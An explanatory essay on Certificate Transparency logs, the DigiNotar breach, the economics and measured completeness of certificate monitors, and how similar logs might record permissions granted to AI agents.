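# Would people and firms monitor credentials issued in their name? Evidence from certificate logs and its bearing on AI agents

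## How certificate logs expose a false certificate, and what a log of AI agent authority would record

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone, including a website's owner, can search the logs and find a certificate that someone obtained in the website's name without permission. Google engineers outlined CT in 2011, and the major browsers now enforce it. Several authors have since proposed similar logs for AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending email or buying goods. These logs would list the permissions that people and firms give their agents.

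Certificates and agent permissions are both credentials, which are signed digital records that let the holder act under someone's name or prove a right to use that name. The principal is the person or firm behind the name. A certificate's principal is the domain owner, and an AI agent's is the user or company it serves. Neither kind of log can distinguish genuine entries from false ones, because only the principal knows what they agreed to. The value of the logs therefore depends on whether principals check them, and on who does if principals do not.

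### Website certificates and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens a secure connection, it receives an encryption key and needs to know that the key belongs to the website and not to an eavesdropper in between. A certificate ties the key to the website's domain name. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to check this link. Before signing, the CA asks the applicant to prove control of the domain, for instance by placing a random value in the domain's public address records. In *Certificate Transparency* (2014), the Google engineer Ben Laurie counted several hundred CAs, any of which can vouch for any domain, so a domain owner is exposed to the mistakes of companies it has never dealt with. A CA's mistake is called misissuance when it issues a certificate that the domain owner did not authorise or that breaks the issuing rules.

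In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the official investigation, dates the break-in to 17 June and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. One certificate covered every subdomain of google.com. For weeks an attacker used it to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

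DigiNotar found part of the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the rogue certificates that it knew of but missed the one for google.com, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion. The Google certificate became known only on 28 August, when a Gmail user reported a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome gave the warning because Google had built in extra checks for its own certificates, a protection that few other domains had. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day and was bankrupt by 20 September.

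Google had no list on which it could have found the certificate earlier. Three months after the breach became public, Adam Langley, who was designing CT with Laurie, proposed one in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. The post does not mention DigiNotar, though Laurie's later account opens with it. CT would publish the full set of certificates, and each website would check it for false ones. Langley called the site "the only real authority" on whether a certificate was false. An outside observer cannot infer that an unfamiliar certificate is false, since a site may run different certificates on different servers or try a new one on a few visitors.

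### The path of one certificate

To get a certificate, the owner of shop.example generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and sends the public one to a CA. After confirming that the owner controls the domain, the CA prepares a precertificate, a draft with the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA needs this draft because the final certificate must carry evidence of logging, and the CA cannot get that evidence without first submitting something to a log.

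The CA sends the draft to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a CA on its list and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency website. Laurie's team had first planned for logs to return proof that the entry was already in the log, but this could take hours or days, and CAs would not accept the delay. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.

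A log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the technical standard, achieves this with a Merkle tree. The tree uses a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data change. For each entry *d*, the log computes SHA-256(0x00 ‖ *d*), where ‖ joins two strings. It then combines neighbouring fingerprints as SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), level by level, until only one remains, called the root, which it signs. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a tree of *n* entries contains a particular certificate, the log supplies the neighbouring fingerprints along the path from that certificate to the root. It needs at most log₂ *n* of them, rounded up, which is three for seven certificates and 30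 for a billion. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries.

When a visitor opens shop.example, the browser checks for SCTs. Chrome rejects a certificate unless it comes with at least two SCTs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, from at least two log operators. This rule applies to certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to the US government page *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. Since 15 June 2026 Google has also required CAs to log every precertificate before they issue the final certificate, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examined five browsers and found that none checks for itself whether a log has added the certificate, partly because the query would reveal to the log's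 operator which sites a person visits. Google instead audits a sample of SCTs from Chrome users who have opted in.

The last role is the monitor, a person or service that searches a log for entries under particular names. A monitor downloads the signed root, fetches the entries, recomputes the tree to confirm that the entries match the root, and repeats this whenever the root changes. The owner of shop.example could run a monitor, but CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day, so most owners would find it easier to use a third-party monitor, a service that searches the logs for its customers and sends them alerts.

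The log never checks whether the domain owner agreed to the certificate. It verifies the chain of signatures, which keeps out spam and identifies the responsible CA. DigiNotar's certificate for google.com would have passed because the signature on it was genuine. Laurie wrote that the log "makes no judgment on the correctness of the certificate". But if browsers had enforced CT in 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the certificate to public logs before using it, and Google could have found it there within about a day.

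### Five conditions for catching a false certificate

Detection in time to limit the harm requires all of the following:

1. The certificate enters a public log. Browser rules make this likely, although a dishonest log can issue an SCT and leave the entry out, or present different trees to different readers.
2. A monitor retrieves the entry. The data are public, but monitors can miss entries.
3. The principal hears about it, from an alert or from a search of the log.
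4. The principal recognises the certificate as unauthorised.
5. Someone acts on it. Usually the owner asks the CA to revoke the certificate, and the CA has to comply.

If any of the five conditions fails, the false certificate stays in use, so the chance of success is never higher than that of the least likely condition. Cryptography secures the first condition and helps with the second. The other three depend largely on people and their routines, as the designers knew. Laurie and colleagues warn in the standard that an SCT does not guarantee a proper certificate, since the owner might not have checked the logs or the CA might have refused to revoke. They leave the owner's response to existing business procedures, and Treitz also treats everything after detection as outside CT.

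Evidence from other fields suggests that the human steps are the ones to doubt. In *SoK*, a review of log-based transparency systems, Hicks (2023) draws on research in law, economics and philosophy and finds that publishing information often leads no one to act on it. In England, for example, the government replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish datasets, and accountability weakened. The parallel is loose, because council accounts are harder to interpret than a list of certificates under one's own name, but it gives some reason to question the assumption that people will read what is published.

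In the DigiNotar case, the rogue Google certificate worked for weeks before anyone outside the attack recognised it, but it was revoked within a day of the forum post. Fuller remedies took longer and caused more disruption. Laurie recounts that when browsers and others withdrew trust from DigiNotar altogether, the Dutch temporarily could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically, because government services relied on the same CA.

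### What a grant log would contain

An AI agent today usually gains access to a service through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an application may read one's files. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) notes that services often record an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, find that existing audit records capture isolated events but don't consistently show who delegated what to whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes one remedy, a token that the user signs. The token refers to both the user's and the agent's identities, limits what the agent may do, and has an expiry time.

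A grant is a credential or permission of this sort: it gives an agent or application authority to act for a principal, with a stated scope and end date. A grant log would be a tamper-evident record of grants. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Counterpart in a website certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ruth Adler | Domain name |
| Agent key | Public key of a shopping agent, fingerprint 9c41…e07b | Public key of the website |
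| Scope | Purchases up to $500 in total | None: the certificate identifies the site and gives no spending power |
| End date | 31 March 2027 | Expiry date |
| Issuer | Northgate Pay, a payment service | CA |

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) is the closest existing proposal, though it is an individual's draft with no standing as an internet standard. The user signs a receipt that lists permitted and forbidden operations, a time window, and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions to the agent. The receipt enters an append-only log, preferably one modelled on CT, before the agent starts work. Nelson mainly intends the receipt to prove what the user authorised if the user and operator later disagree. The same log could also be used to find grants that the user never made.

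Other designs record what agents do. *Right to History* (2026) applies CT's data structure to every action an agent takes on a computer, and Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, specifies an audit log for agent operations that follows the second version of CT. Such logs help investigators after an incident, but they are hard for a principal to read because they hold so many entries. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests within seconds. A grant log would hold one entry for that agent instead of one for each request.

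Two features of CT do not carry over easily to AI agents. First, CT has the website's operator decide whether a certificate is legitimate. Laurie's design constraints ruled out leaving that decision to end users, who already fail to understand certificate warnings. But the principal of a personal AI agent is the end user, who would therefore have to judge the log entries. Second, a certificate names a public website, while the sample entry discloses that Ruth Adler has a shopping agent and how much it may spend. South warns that traceable agents could allow others to build profiles of their users. If the log hid names to prevent this, fewer outsiders could monitor it.

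### Forged, over-broad and forgotten grants

Langley and Laurie designed CT to expose credentials forged without the principal's involvement. A grant log would also contain forged grants. If an intruder broke into Northgate Pay and issued a grant in Adler's name to the intruder's own key, the case would resemble DigiNotar, and Adler could recognise the entry because she had never approved that agent. Requiring the principal's signature makes this kind of forgery harder. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways for one organisation's agent to hand work to another's. If only the receiving side signs, an attacker with that side's key can forge the other's approval, but the verifier rejects the forgery if both sides must sign. An attacker who stole the principal's key could still produce a valid signature, and the log would then be one of the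 few places where the principal might see the forged grant.

A grant can also be broader than its principal intended. Adler may have wanted a $60 printer but accepted an approval screen that offered a $500 allowance for goods of any kind. Often the principal has no narrower option. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "files.read" does not express the purpose of the task, which documents it concerns, who may receive them, or that access should end when the task does. Frequent requests make this worse, and South expects people with dozens of agents to start approving by reflex. Adler cannot find the mistake by comparing the log with her record of approvals, because both show $500. She has to remember what she wanted and notice that the entry goes further. Under Nelson's proposal, the agent rehearses the task without real access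 before any grant is made, while software records what it tries to reach. The user then reads a plain-language summary and signs a receipt that covers only what the user approves.

Other grants were correct when the principal made them but are no longer needed. Adler buys the printer in January and stops using the agent, but its authority lasts until the end of March. South warns that when a company removes a retired agent carelessly, it leaves "orphaned privileges" that can serve as a lasting back door. A CT-style alert comes too early to catch this problem, because it goes out when the entry is new and the grant is still correct. Either someone has to review old entries or grants have to expire soon. Even a principal who remembers a grant may find it hard to withdraw. If Adler's agent has passed part of its authority to other agents in tokens that work offline, South sees no clear, immediate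 way to extend her revocation to them.

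## When watching pays: incentives, free riding and the chance of detection

The conditions for catching a false certificate translate into a rough probability. Assume that browser rules have already forced the certificate into a public log, and let

- *w* be the share of principals whose names a monitor watches,
- *c* be the monitor's completeness, the share of relevant log entries that it returns, and
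- *r* be the chance that a principal who receives an alert recognises the certificate as unauthorised and acts on it.

If an attacker obtains one false certificate for a name chosen at random, the principal catches it with probability *p* = *w* × *c* × *r*. The values used here are invented to illustrate the formula, although researchers have measured completeness and counted sign-ups for real services. With *w* = 0.1, *c* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, *p* is 3.5%. Perfect monitors and perfectly attentive owners (*c* = *r* = 1) would raise it only to 10%, because nobody watches the other 90% of names.

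An attacker who issues false certificates in bulk is more likely to be detected. If each certificate has an independent chance *p* of being detected, the chance that at least one of *n* is detected is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is slightly better than even for 20 certificates and about 97% for 100. One discovery can expose the rest, because it leads investigators to the CA that signed them.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all the false certificates name the same domain and no monitor watches that domain, issuing more of them adds little to the risk of detection. Similarly, a monitor that cannot read one unusual certificate will probably miss every other certificate of that kind. An attacker who knows which names nobody watches can avoid detection completely by targeting only those names.

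| False certificates | Each for a different random name | All for one random name | All for unwatched names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 9.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 97% | 10% | 0% |

A log with few watchers can therefore expose a careless or compromised CA but still give almost no protection to a small firm that an attacker has singled out. Attackers usually cannot see who subscribes to a monitor, but they can guess, because a bank is more likely than a village bakery to watch for certificates issued in its name.

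### What watching is worth to one principal

A principal deciding whether to watch can ignore *w* and compare a yearly benefit with a yearly cost. Watching pays if

*q* × *c* × *r* × *L* > *k*,

where *q* is the chance in a given year that someone issues an unauthorised credential in the principal's name, *L* is the loss that a timely discovery would avert, and *k* is the yearly cost of watching.

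Suppose that *q* is one in a thousand, *c* × *r* is 0.35 as before, and *L* is $50,000. The benefit of watching is then $17.50 a year. Even if the monitor is free, the principal has to read its notices, nearly all of which will concern genuine certificates. At two minutes a notice and $60 an hour, reading six notices a year costs $12, which is less than the benefit, but reading sixty costs $120. Watching breaks even between eight and nine notices a year, and the loss at stake would have to be about $343,000 to justify reading sixty.

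The answer depends heavily on *q*, which few principals could estimate. If *q* were one in a hundred, the benefit would be $175, enough to cover the cost of reading the sixty notices. If it were one in ten thousand, the benefit would be $1.75, less than the cost of reading one. It is reasonable for a large webmail provider to watch closely and for a hobbyist not to bother. A principal can also switch alerts on and leave them unread, which costs nothing and brings *r* close to zero. A high sign-up figure therefore would not prove that anyone was watching.

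AI agents make watching less worthwhile for the principal. An agent that receives a new grant every working day would generate about 250 notices a year, at a cost of $500. With the same *q*, *c* and *r*, the loss at stake would have to exceed $1.4 million for watching to pay. If the most that a forged grant could take from Ruth Adler, the invented user of a shopping agent, were $500, the benefit of watching would be less than 18 cents a year. An intruder might forge a much larger grant, so *L* depends on the most that the payment service would honour in her name.

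Short expiry times reduce the harm a stolen or forgotten grant can do, but they also reduce how much harm an alert can prevent. If a grant log had the same 24-hour deadline as most CT logs, the alert for a one-hour grant could arrive long after the grant had expired. The alert would still reveal a bad issuer and might prevent the next forgery, but it would be too late to prevent the first loss.

A grant log for busy agents would therefore need to produce far fewer notices than it has entries. It could record only the standing permission under which an agent obtains its short-lived grants. Alternatively, software could reconcile the entries with a record of what the principal authorised and report only the mismatches. The cost *k* would then depend on the number of mismatches and the work of keeping that record accurate.

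### Why principals watch too little

The $17.50 is only the principal's own benefit. A principal who exposes a bad CA also protects every other domain owner, since that CA could have issued false certificates for any of them. If each discovery would save other domain owners $500,000 in total, their expected benefit is 0.00035 × $500,000, or $175 a year. Reading sixty notices would then cost $120 and be worth $192.50 to everyone together. But the principal who reads them gains only $17.50, and so has good reason to leave the job to others, which economists call free riding.

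Acting on a discovery takes effort too. *IKP* (Matsumoto and Reischuk, 2017) lists the options for someone who finds a false certificate. The finder can ask the CA to revoke it, but a malicious CA may refuse, and some widely used browsers did not check for revocation at the time. Browser makers can block a certificate, but are unlikely to do so for a little-known site. A lawsuit may be slow and expensive, and CAs operate in about 52 countries. The harm falls mainly on the website and its visitors. A large CA may face few consequences because removing it from browsers would cut off too many sites.

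Free riding also leaves a domain owner exposed to a single false certificate aimed at them, because outsiders cannot recognise it as false. Other people's monitoring does protect the owner against a CA that issues many false certificates, since somebody is likely to notice one.

### Delegating the work to one monitor

Lenders have a similar problem when many of them finance one firm. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explained banks as a way to reduce the cost of monitoring borrowers. Savers deposit money with a bank, and the bank checks the borrower once on behalf of them all.

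A simplified version of the model appears in Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*. Delegation pays when

*K* + *D* ≤ min[*S*, *m* × *K*].

Here *K* is the cost of monitoring once, *D* is the cost of giving the delegate a reason to do the job properly, *S* is the saving that monitoring brings, and *m* is the number of lenders. The right-hand side is the cost of the cheaper alternative, either going without monitoring or having every lender do it.

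In Diamond's example, a firm borrows $1 million from 10,000 people, who lend $100 each. Its project will bring in $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, and only the firm sees the result. Lenders who cannot check must threaten to close the firm whenever it pays less than it owes, because otherwise it would always claim the bad result. When the result is bad, they carry out the threat and destroy $1 million of value. Monitoring would avoid this, so *S* is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Checking would cost each lender $200, twice what they lent, or $2 million in total. One delegate can check for all of them for $200, so delegation is worthwhile as long as *D* is no more than $199,800.

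But the delegate may not do the work. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) imagines the banker and the borrower agreeing to tell depositors that the project brought in the lower amount. Depositors cannot verify whether the banker monitored the borrower. Banks deal with this by promising depositors a fixed sum and facing liquidation if they do not pay it. Diversification lowers *D* because a bank with many unrelated loans can predict its total income fairly well, so it seldom fails through bad luck alone.

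A third-party monitor for certificates brings the same saving, since it reads the logs once for thousands of customers. But it differs from a bank in two ways. A depositor finds out whether the bank has paid, whereas a monitor's customer hears nothing if there is no false certificate and also hears nothing if the monitor misses one, so neglect can go unnoticed for years. The monitor also cannot learn from the log whether the domain owner agreed to a certificate, while a bank can learn what a borrower earned. The customer therefore still has to judge the notices, and the $12 and $120 in the earlier example are entirely the cost of doing so.

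When an attacker chooses whom to target, delegating monitoring to a service helps only the principals who use it. A cheap service may persuade more principals to sign up and so raise *w*, but the attacker can still choose someone who has not.

### Holding the monitor to account

In September 2026, Treitz and Robert Künnemann published a formal analysis showing what CT can prove when a monitor does its job. They modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for attacks, on the assumption that the cryptography is unbreakable. They tested for accountability, which requires that if a browser accepts a certificate the domain owner did not authorise, the evidence identifies everyone responsible and nobody who is innocent.

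They compared plain CT with two additions. In auditing, which Chrome already uses, participating browsers send whole certificates and their signed timestamps to a monitor. In gossiping, an academic proposal, browsers send the monitor only the signed log summaries they have received.

| Arrangement | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a guilty CA | Can it identify a log that hides entries? |
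|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | The monitor and the logs | No |
| CT with auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| CT with gossiping | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

Plain CT fails when a log is dishonest because the log can hide the false certificate from the monitor. Auditing solves this by giving the monitor the certificate, signed by the CA. Gossiping lets the monitor detect that a log has shown different contents to different readers, but without the certificate the monitor cannot tell whether a CA did anything wrong.

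All three results need an honest monitor that knows the "ground truth", meaning which certificates the domain owner authorised. In the model, the owner supplies this information. The guarantees also cover only certificates that somebody checks. In terms of the detection formula, the proofs concern the quality of the evidence once a monitor has compared a certificate with the owner's records, not how many owners have a monitor or keep such records.

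Treitz and Künnemann consider it realistic for companies to run their own monitors under plain CT. Auditing makes this harder, because the monitor has to handle a heavy load of certificates from every participating browser, and a slow monitor would delay the people browsing. They add that if every web server could be trusted with this task, certificates would be unnecessary. Google runs the auditing monitor for Chrome, so the arrangement with the strongest guarantee is also the one that requires principals to trust a large outside party.

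A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and raise no alarm. To expose such monitors, the two researchers add signed receipts to their model. The monitor signs a receipt for each certificate that a browser sends it, and the browser can refuse to proceed without one. If the owner later discovers the false certificate, the receipt proves that the monitor saw it and failed to report it. With these receipts, there is enough evidence to identify guilty CAs, logs and monitors, even if none of them is assumed to be honest.

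Receipts partly give a monitor's customers what Diamond's depositors already have, an outward sign that the delegate neglected its work. But receipts come late, because the owner must first find the false certificate some other way and then get the receipt from a browser that saw it. The researchers suggest that owners could pose as ordinary users and test the monitor from time to time. They describe receipts as an illustration of what is possible, and nobody has yet developed them into a full proposal.

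### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have also studied the choice between watching directly and relying on complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what the agencies do, for example by reading documents and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress prefers fire alarms because others do much of the work and Congress can focus on cases that somebody cares about, so what looks like neglect may be a sensible way to supervise.

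CT is mostly a fire alarm, since it publishes certificates and relies on domain owners to complain. But a working alarm needs more than public information. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the article also mention standing to challenge an agency in court and help for people who want to act together. Domain owners have a form of standing, the right to have a false certificate revoked. Help with acting together is harder to find. An industry affected by a government agency often has a trade association, but a thousand small firms that face the same risk have no obvious body to watch for them.

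A targeted attacker can defeat a fire alarm by choosing a domain owner who will not raise it, but a patrol is harder to avoid because the inspector chooses what to check. Suppose an inspector picked 1% of all new certificates at random and asked the domain owners whether they had authorised them. If half the owners of false certificates answered promptly and correctly, each false certificate would have only a 0.5% chance of being discovered, whether or not its owner had ever heard of CT. The chance of discovering at least one in a hundred false certificates would be 39%. Such a patrol would be very expensive, because checking 1% of certificates at the current rate of issuance would require hundreds of thousands of enquiries a day.

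Chrome's auditing is a kind of patrol, but it has a different weakness. Because it samples the certificates users encounter, it can miss an attack on only a few of them. If participating browsers report a certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker shows false certificates to *n* of them, Treitz and Künnemann put the risk of detection at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. DigiNotar's false Google certificate reached roughly 300,000 users. If one in a hundred of them had taken part, and *p* were one in a thousand (again for illustration), the chance that at least one browser reported it would have been about 95%. An attacker who showed the certificate to a single participating user would face a risk of 0.1%. In either case, the monitor would still need the owner's records to know that a properly logged certificate was false.

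### Paying whoever reports a false certificate

Matsumoto and Reischuk designed IKP (Instant Karma PKI) to make watching profitable for strangers. PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of certificates and CAs. Each participating domain owner publishes a policy as a small program that accepts or rejects a certificate. A policy might accept certificates only from two named CAs, or only for public keys on a list. Anyone can run the program and reach the same answer as the owner.

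The owner also buys a kind of insurance from a CA. If someone reports a certificate that breaks the policy, the system makes the payments automatically. In the paper's example, the insurance costs $299, the owner of the affected domain receives $2,990 plus part of a further $150, and the person who reported the certificate receives $100. Every report costs $5, which discourages people from reporting everything they see, so a reporter gains $95 if correct and loses $5 if mistaken. The CA that issued the false certificate pays $3,090. The payments also ensure that a CA cannot profit by issuing a false certificate and sharing the proceeds with the owner and the reporter. Matsumoto and Reischuk built a prototype on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs and transfer money, but Ethereum's limits on computation at the time prevented it from reading a full certificate.

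For enrolled domains, this raises two terms of the detection formula. It raises *c* because other readers may catch an entry that one monitor misses, and *r* because the policy program takes over recognition. It also reduces free riding, because the reporter receives a share of the benefit to others.

The reward may still be too small to attract many people. If one in a thousand enrolled domains has a false certificate issued for it each year, a reporter who finds every one first will earn an average of 9.5 cents per domain a year. To cover $10,000 in yearly expenses, the reporter would need about 105,000 enrolled domains and no competitors. If the scheme worked, CAs would make fewer mistakes and reporters would earn even less.

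A targeted attacker can get around the scheme. Only enrolled domains have policies, and the policies are public, so the attacker can look up which domains have none. A forged certificate can also satisfy a loose policy. If a domain accepts any certificate from a certain CA, and an intruder breaks into that CA, the program will approve the intruder's forged certificates. A list of permitted keys would prevent this if the domain's owner keeps it up to date.

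The attacker can also use a CA that has not joined IKP. The reporter then only gets the $5 fee back, because larger rewards would drain the common fund and encourage outside CAs to collude with domain owners. Matsumoto and Reischuk also note that an attacker may show a certificate to only a few chosen visitors, so that nobody else knows it exists. Their paper predates Chrome's logging rule, which has made such certificates much harder to hide. They did not try to defend against governments that force a CA to issue a false certificate, since a financial penalty is unlikely to deter an attacker with an almost unlimited budget.

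## Measurements of how complete certificate monitors are

Most domain owners who want to hear about false certificates depend on a third-party monitor, which can warn them only about the entries it finds. Researchers measured the share of known certificates that several services returned, which is *c* in the detection formula, in 2018 and 2019, and again in 2020. The better services returned more than 99% of the certificates for less popular websites, but even the best missed about an eighth of those for the thousand most visited sites.

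### The cost of reading the logs oneself

A domain owner can avoid third-party monitors by reading the logs directly. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), gave the first estimate of the work involved. In October 2018 they found 50 active logs that accepted ordinary website certificates. Together these logs had grown by about 7.8 million entries, or 44 GB, a day since June. Many entries were duplicates, because CAs submit each certificate to several logs. Chrome then required a timestamp from at least one Google log, so an owner could find every certificate Chrome would accept by reading nine Google logs. Those nine, the smallest sufficient set, grew by about 5 million entries, or 28 GB, a day.

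Li and colleagues concluded that running a monitor was impractical for ordinary domain owners. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the software has to run continuously, follow changes to the list of logs and read certificates that break the format rules. Bandwidth was probably not the main obstacle, since Li and colleagues estimated that a connection of 5 megabits per second could carry the new entries from all 50 logs. An owner who watches one name also would not have to store the 15 TB that the logs already held.

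The load on monitors has grown since 2018. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the first study, reports that the logs Apple approved gained 10.8 million entries, or 61 GB, a day in 2020. Sun and colleagues later put the daily download at 15 million entries and 85 GB. A vendor's blog post, TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026 to Detect Technologies* (2026), allows a rough estimate for 2026. If all 8.7 billion were new log entries, the logs would have grown by about 97 million entries a day, or more than 500 GB at the average entry size of 2018. The nine-log shortcut also no longer works, because Chrome now requires logs from two operators, neither of which has to be Google.

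### Five services and 6,000 websites

Li and colleagues then tested five services that let people search for a domain's certificates: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, and the monitors run by Google and Facebook. In October 2018 they searched for certificates for the 1,000 most visited websites. In January 2019 they added 5,000 sites, drawn at random from five popularity bands covering the rest of the top million. Because the services interpreted the same search differently (some left out subdomains, for example), the researchers adapted their queries to each one. They also removed expired certificates and counted a precertificate and its final certificate as one.

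Nobody has a complete list of the certificates issued for other people's domains, so the researchers combined the certificates that the five services returned for each domain and used them as the reference set. A service's missing share is the fraction of this set that it failed to return. For the top 1,000 sites, the set contained 382,051 certificates for 982 domains and none for the other 18.

| Service | Certificates missing, top 1,000 sites | Domains with incomplete results, of 982 | Certificates missing, sites ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
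|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate (disputed) | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

No service gave complete results for every domain. SSLMate appeared to lack almost half of all certificates for the top sites, yet its results were complete for 83% of the domains. A few very large domains hold so many of the certificates that the missing share is a poor guide to how complete the results are for a typical domain.

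### Gaps concentrate in large domains

Grouping the same 982 domains by the number of certificates they held gives these rates of incomplete results:

| Service | 1 certificate (50 domains) | 2–10 (235 domains) | 11–100 (471 domains) | Over 100 (226 domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 0% | 1% | 7% | 37% |
| crt.sh | 0% | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| Facebook | 0% | 6% | 22% | 77% |
| SSLMate | 0% | 3% | 11% | 46% |
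| Google | 0% | 25% | 57% | 96% |

Among the 471 domains with 11 to 100 certificates, crt.sh was incomplete for 28, or 6%. Li and colleagues print much higher probabilities for this group, such as 26.9% for crt.sh, but that figure is the group's share of all the domains for which crt.sh was incomplete.

The pattern arises partly because a service has more chances to miss a certificate when a domain has more of them. If a service has a 1% chance of missing each certificate, it will give an incomplete answer for 63% of domains with 100 certificates. But the chance of missing a given certificate was also higher for popular sites, where backlogs and limits on search results had more effect. Across all 6,000 sites, 68% to 87% of incomplete answers, depending on the service, lacked ten or fewer certificates.

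For the owner of a small site, using an incomplete monitor is therefore a minor problem compared with using none. In the earlier example, raising *c* from the invented 0.7 to 0.99 would increase the chance of catching a single false certificate from 3.5% to 5%. Incomplete monitoring matters more for principals with many credentials. A firm whose AI agents receive hundreds of grants a day could resemble the large domains in this test, even if its website needed only one certificate.

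### A test with known certificates

In January 2019 the researchers also tested the monitors on a known set of certificates. They obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free CA, for 17 subdomains of two domains they owned. Four services returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 on 6 February, about four weeks after the test began, and did not return the full set until about May.

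These results are compatible with the large gaps in the main test. The 102 certificates were new, whereas many of the gaps for popular sites dated from old interruptions. Most of the certificates Censys missed, for example, had timestamps from four days in October 2017. The test domains also had far too few certificates to reach any limit on search results.

Google's monitor often missed certificates that the logs held only as precertificates. These were the only certificates missing for 396 of the 546 domains where its results were incomplete. The controlled test could not reveal this fault because the logs held both the precertificate and the final certificate in every case.

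The controlled test comes closer to measuring what a small domain owner needs, which is prompt notice of a new certificate. But it was too small to reveal rare failures. A service that missed 2% of certificates at random would still have had a 13% chance of returning all 102.

### The dispute over SSLMate's figure

Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, rejected the results for his company when he replied to *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), a question on a CT policy mailing list. He had corresponded with one of the researchers in 2019. Ayer said the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page responses and had counted precertificates as missing when the service deliberately returned the final certificate instead. He also said they could not name one valid certificate that was really missing. According to Ayer, they took some of this criticism into account before publication,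 but problems remained.

Ayer had a commercial interest, but other evidence also casts doubt on the 47.1% figure. SSLMate blocked searches of amazonaws.com under the researchers' plan, and a search of zendesk.com timed out. Li and colleagues report 43,306 certificates for the first domain and 34,341 for the second. If they counted these the same way as their totals, the two domains account for 43% of the certificates SSLMate appeared to miss. Customers could ask SSLMate for access to such domains, in some cases for a fee, so these gaps would not have affected an ordinary subscriber.

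Ayer also objected that some of the missing certificates came from untrusted CAs, but this explains very little of the published result. The journal version traced the issuers of all 314,344 certificates that at least one service had missed, and only seven certificates came from an untrusted CA.

The journal version did not repeat the main searches, but it narrowed down why certificates were missing. Ten logs held 96.6% of the missing certificates, and crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys read all ten, so these services had lost most of the missing entries while processing or searching them. Certificates issued after more thorough identity checks by the CA were about as likely to be missing as others. Google told the researchers that about 86% of its gaps came from a fault in handling precertificates, which it had fixed in July 2019.

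### Watchers and the 52-day trial

Sun and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, proposed a way to test monitors continuously. A "watcher" sends the same searches to several monitors, pools the answers over many days and reports which certificates each monitor missed. A light watcher does this automatically for a few domains, such as its operator's own. A full watcher covers more domains and also helps to find the causes by training a statistical model to predict which certificates a monitor will miss. People then investigate the features that predict best.

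From 25 January to 16 March 2020, Sun and colleagues ran a prototype on 3,996 domains drawn at random from four popularity bands. The prototype searched the original five services and one run by Entrust, a CA, and collected 964,050 distinct certificates.

| Service | Missed at least once | Missed every time | Time for at least 99% of late certificates to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
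| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

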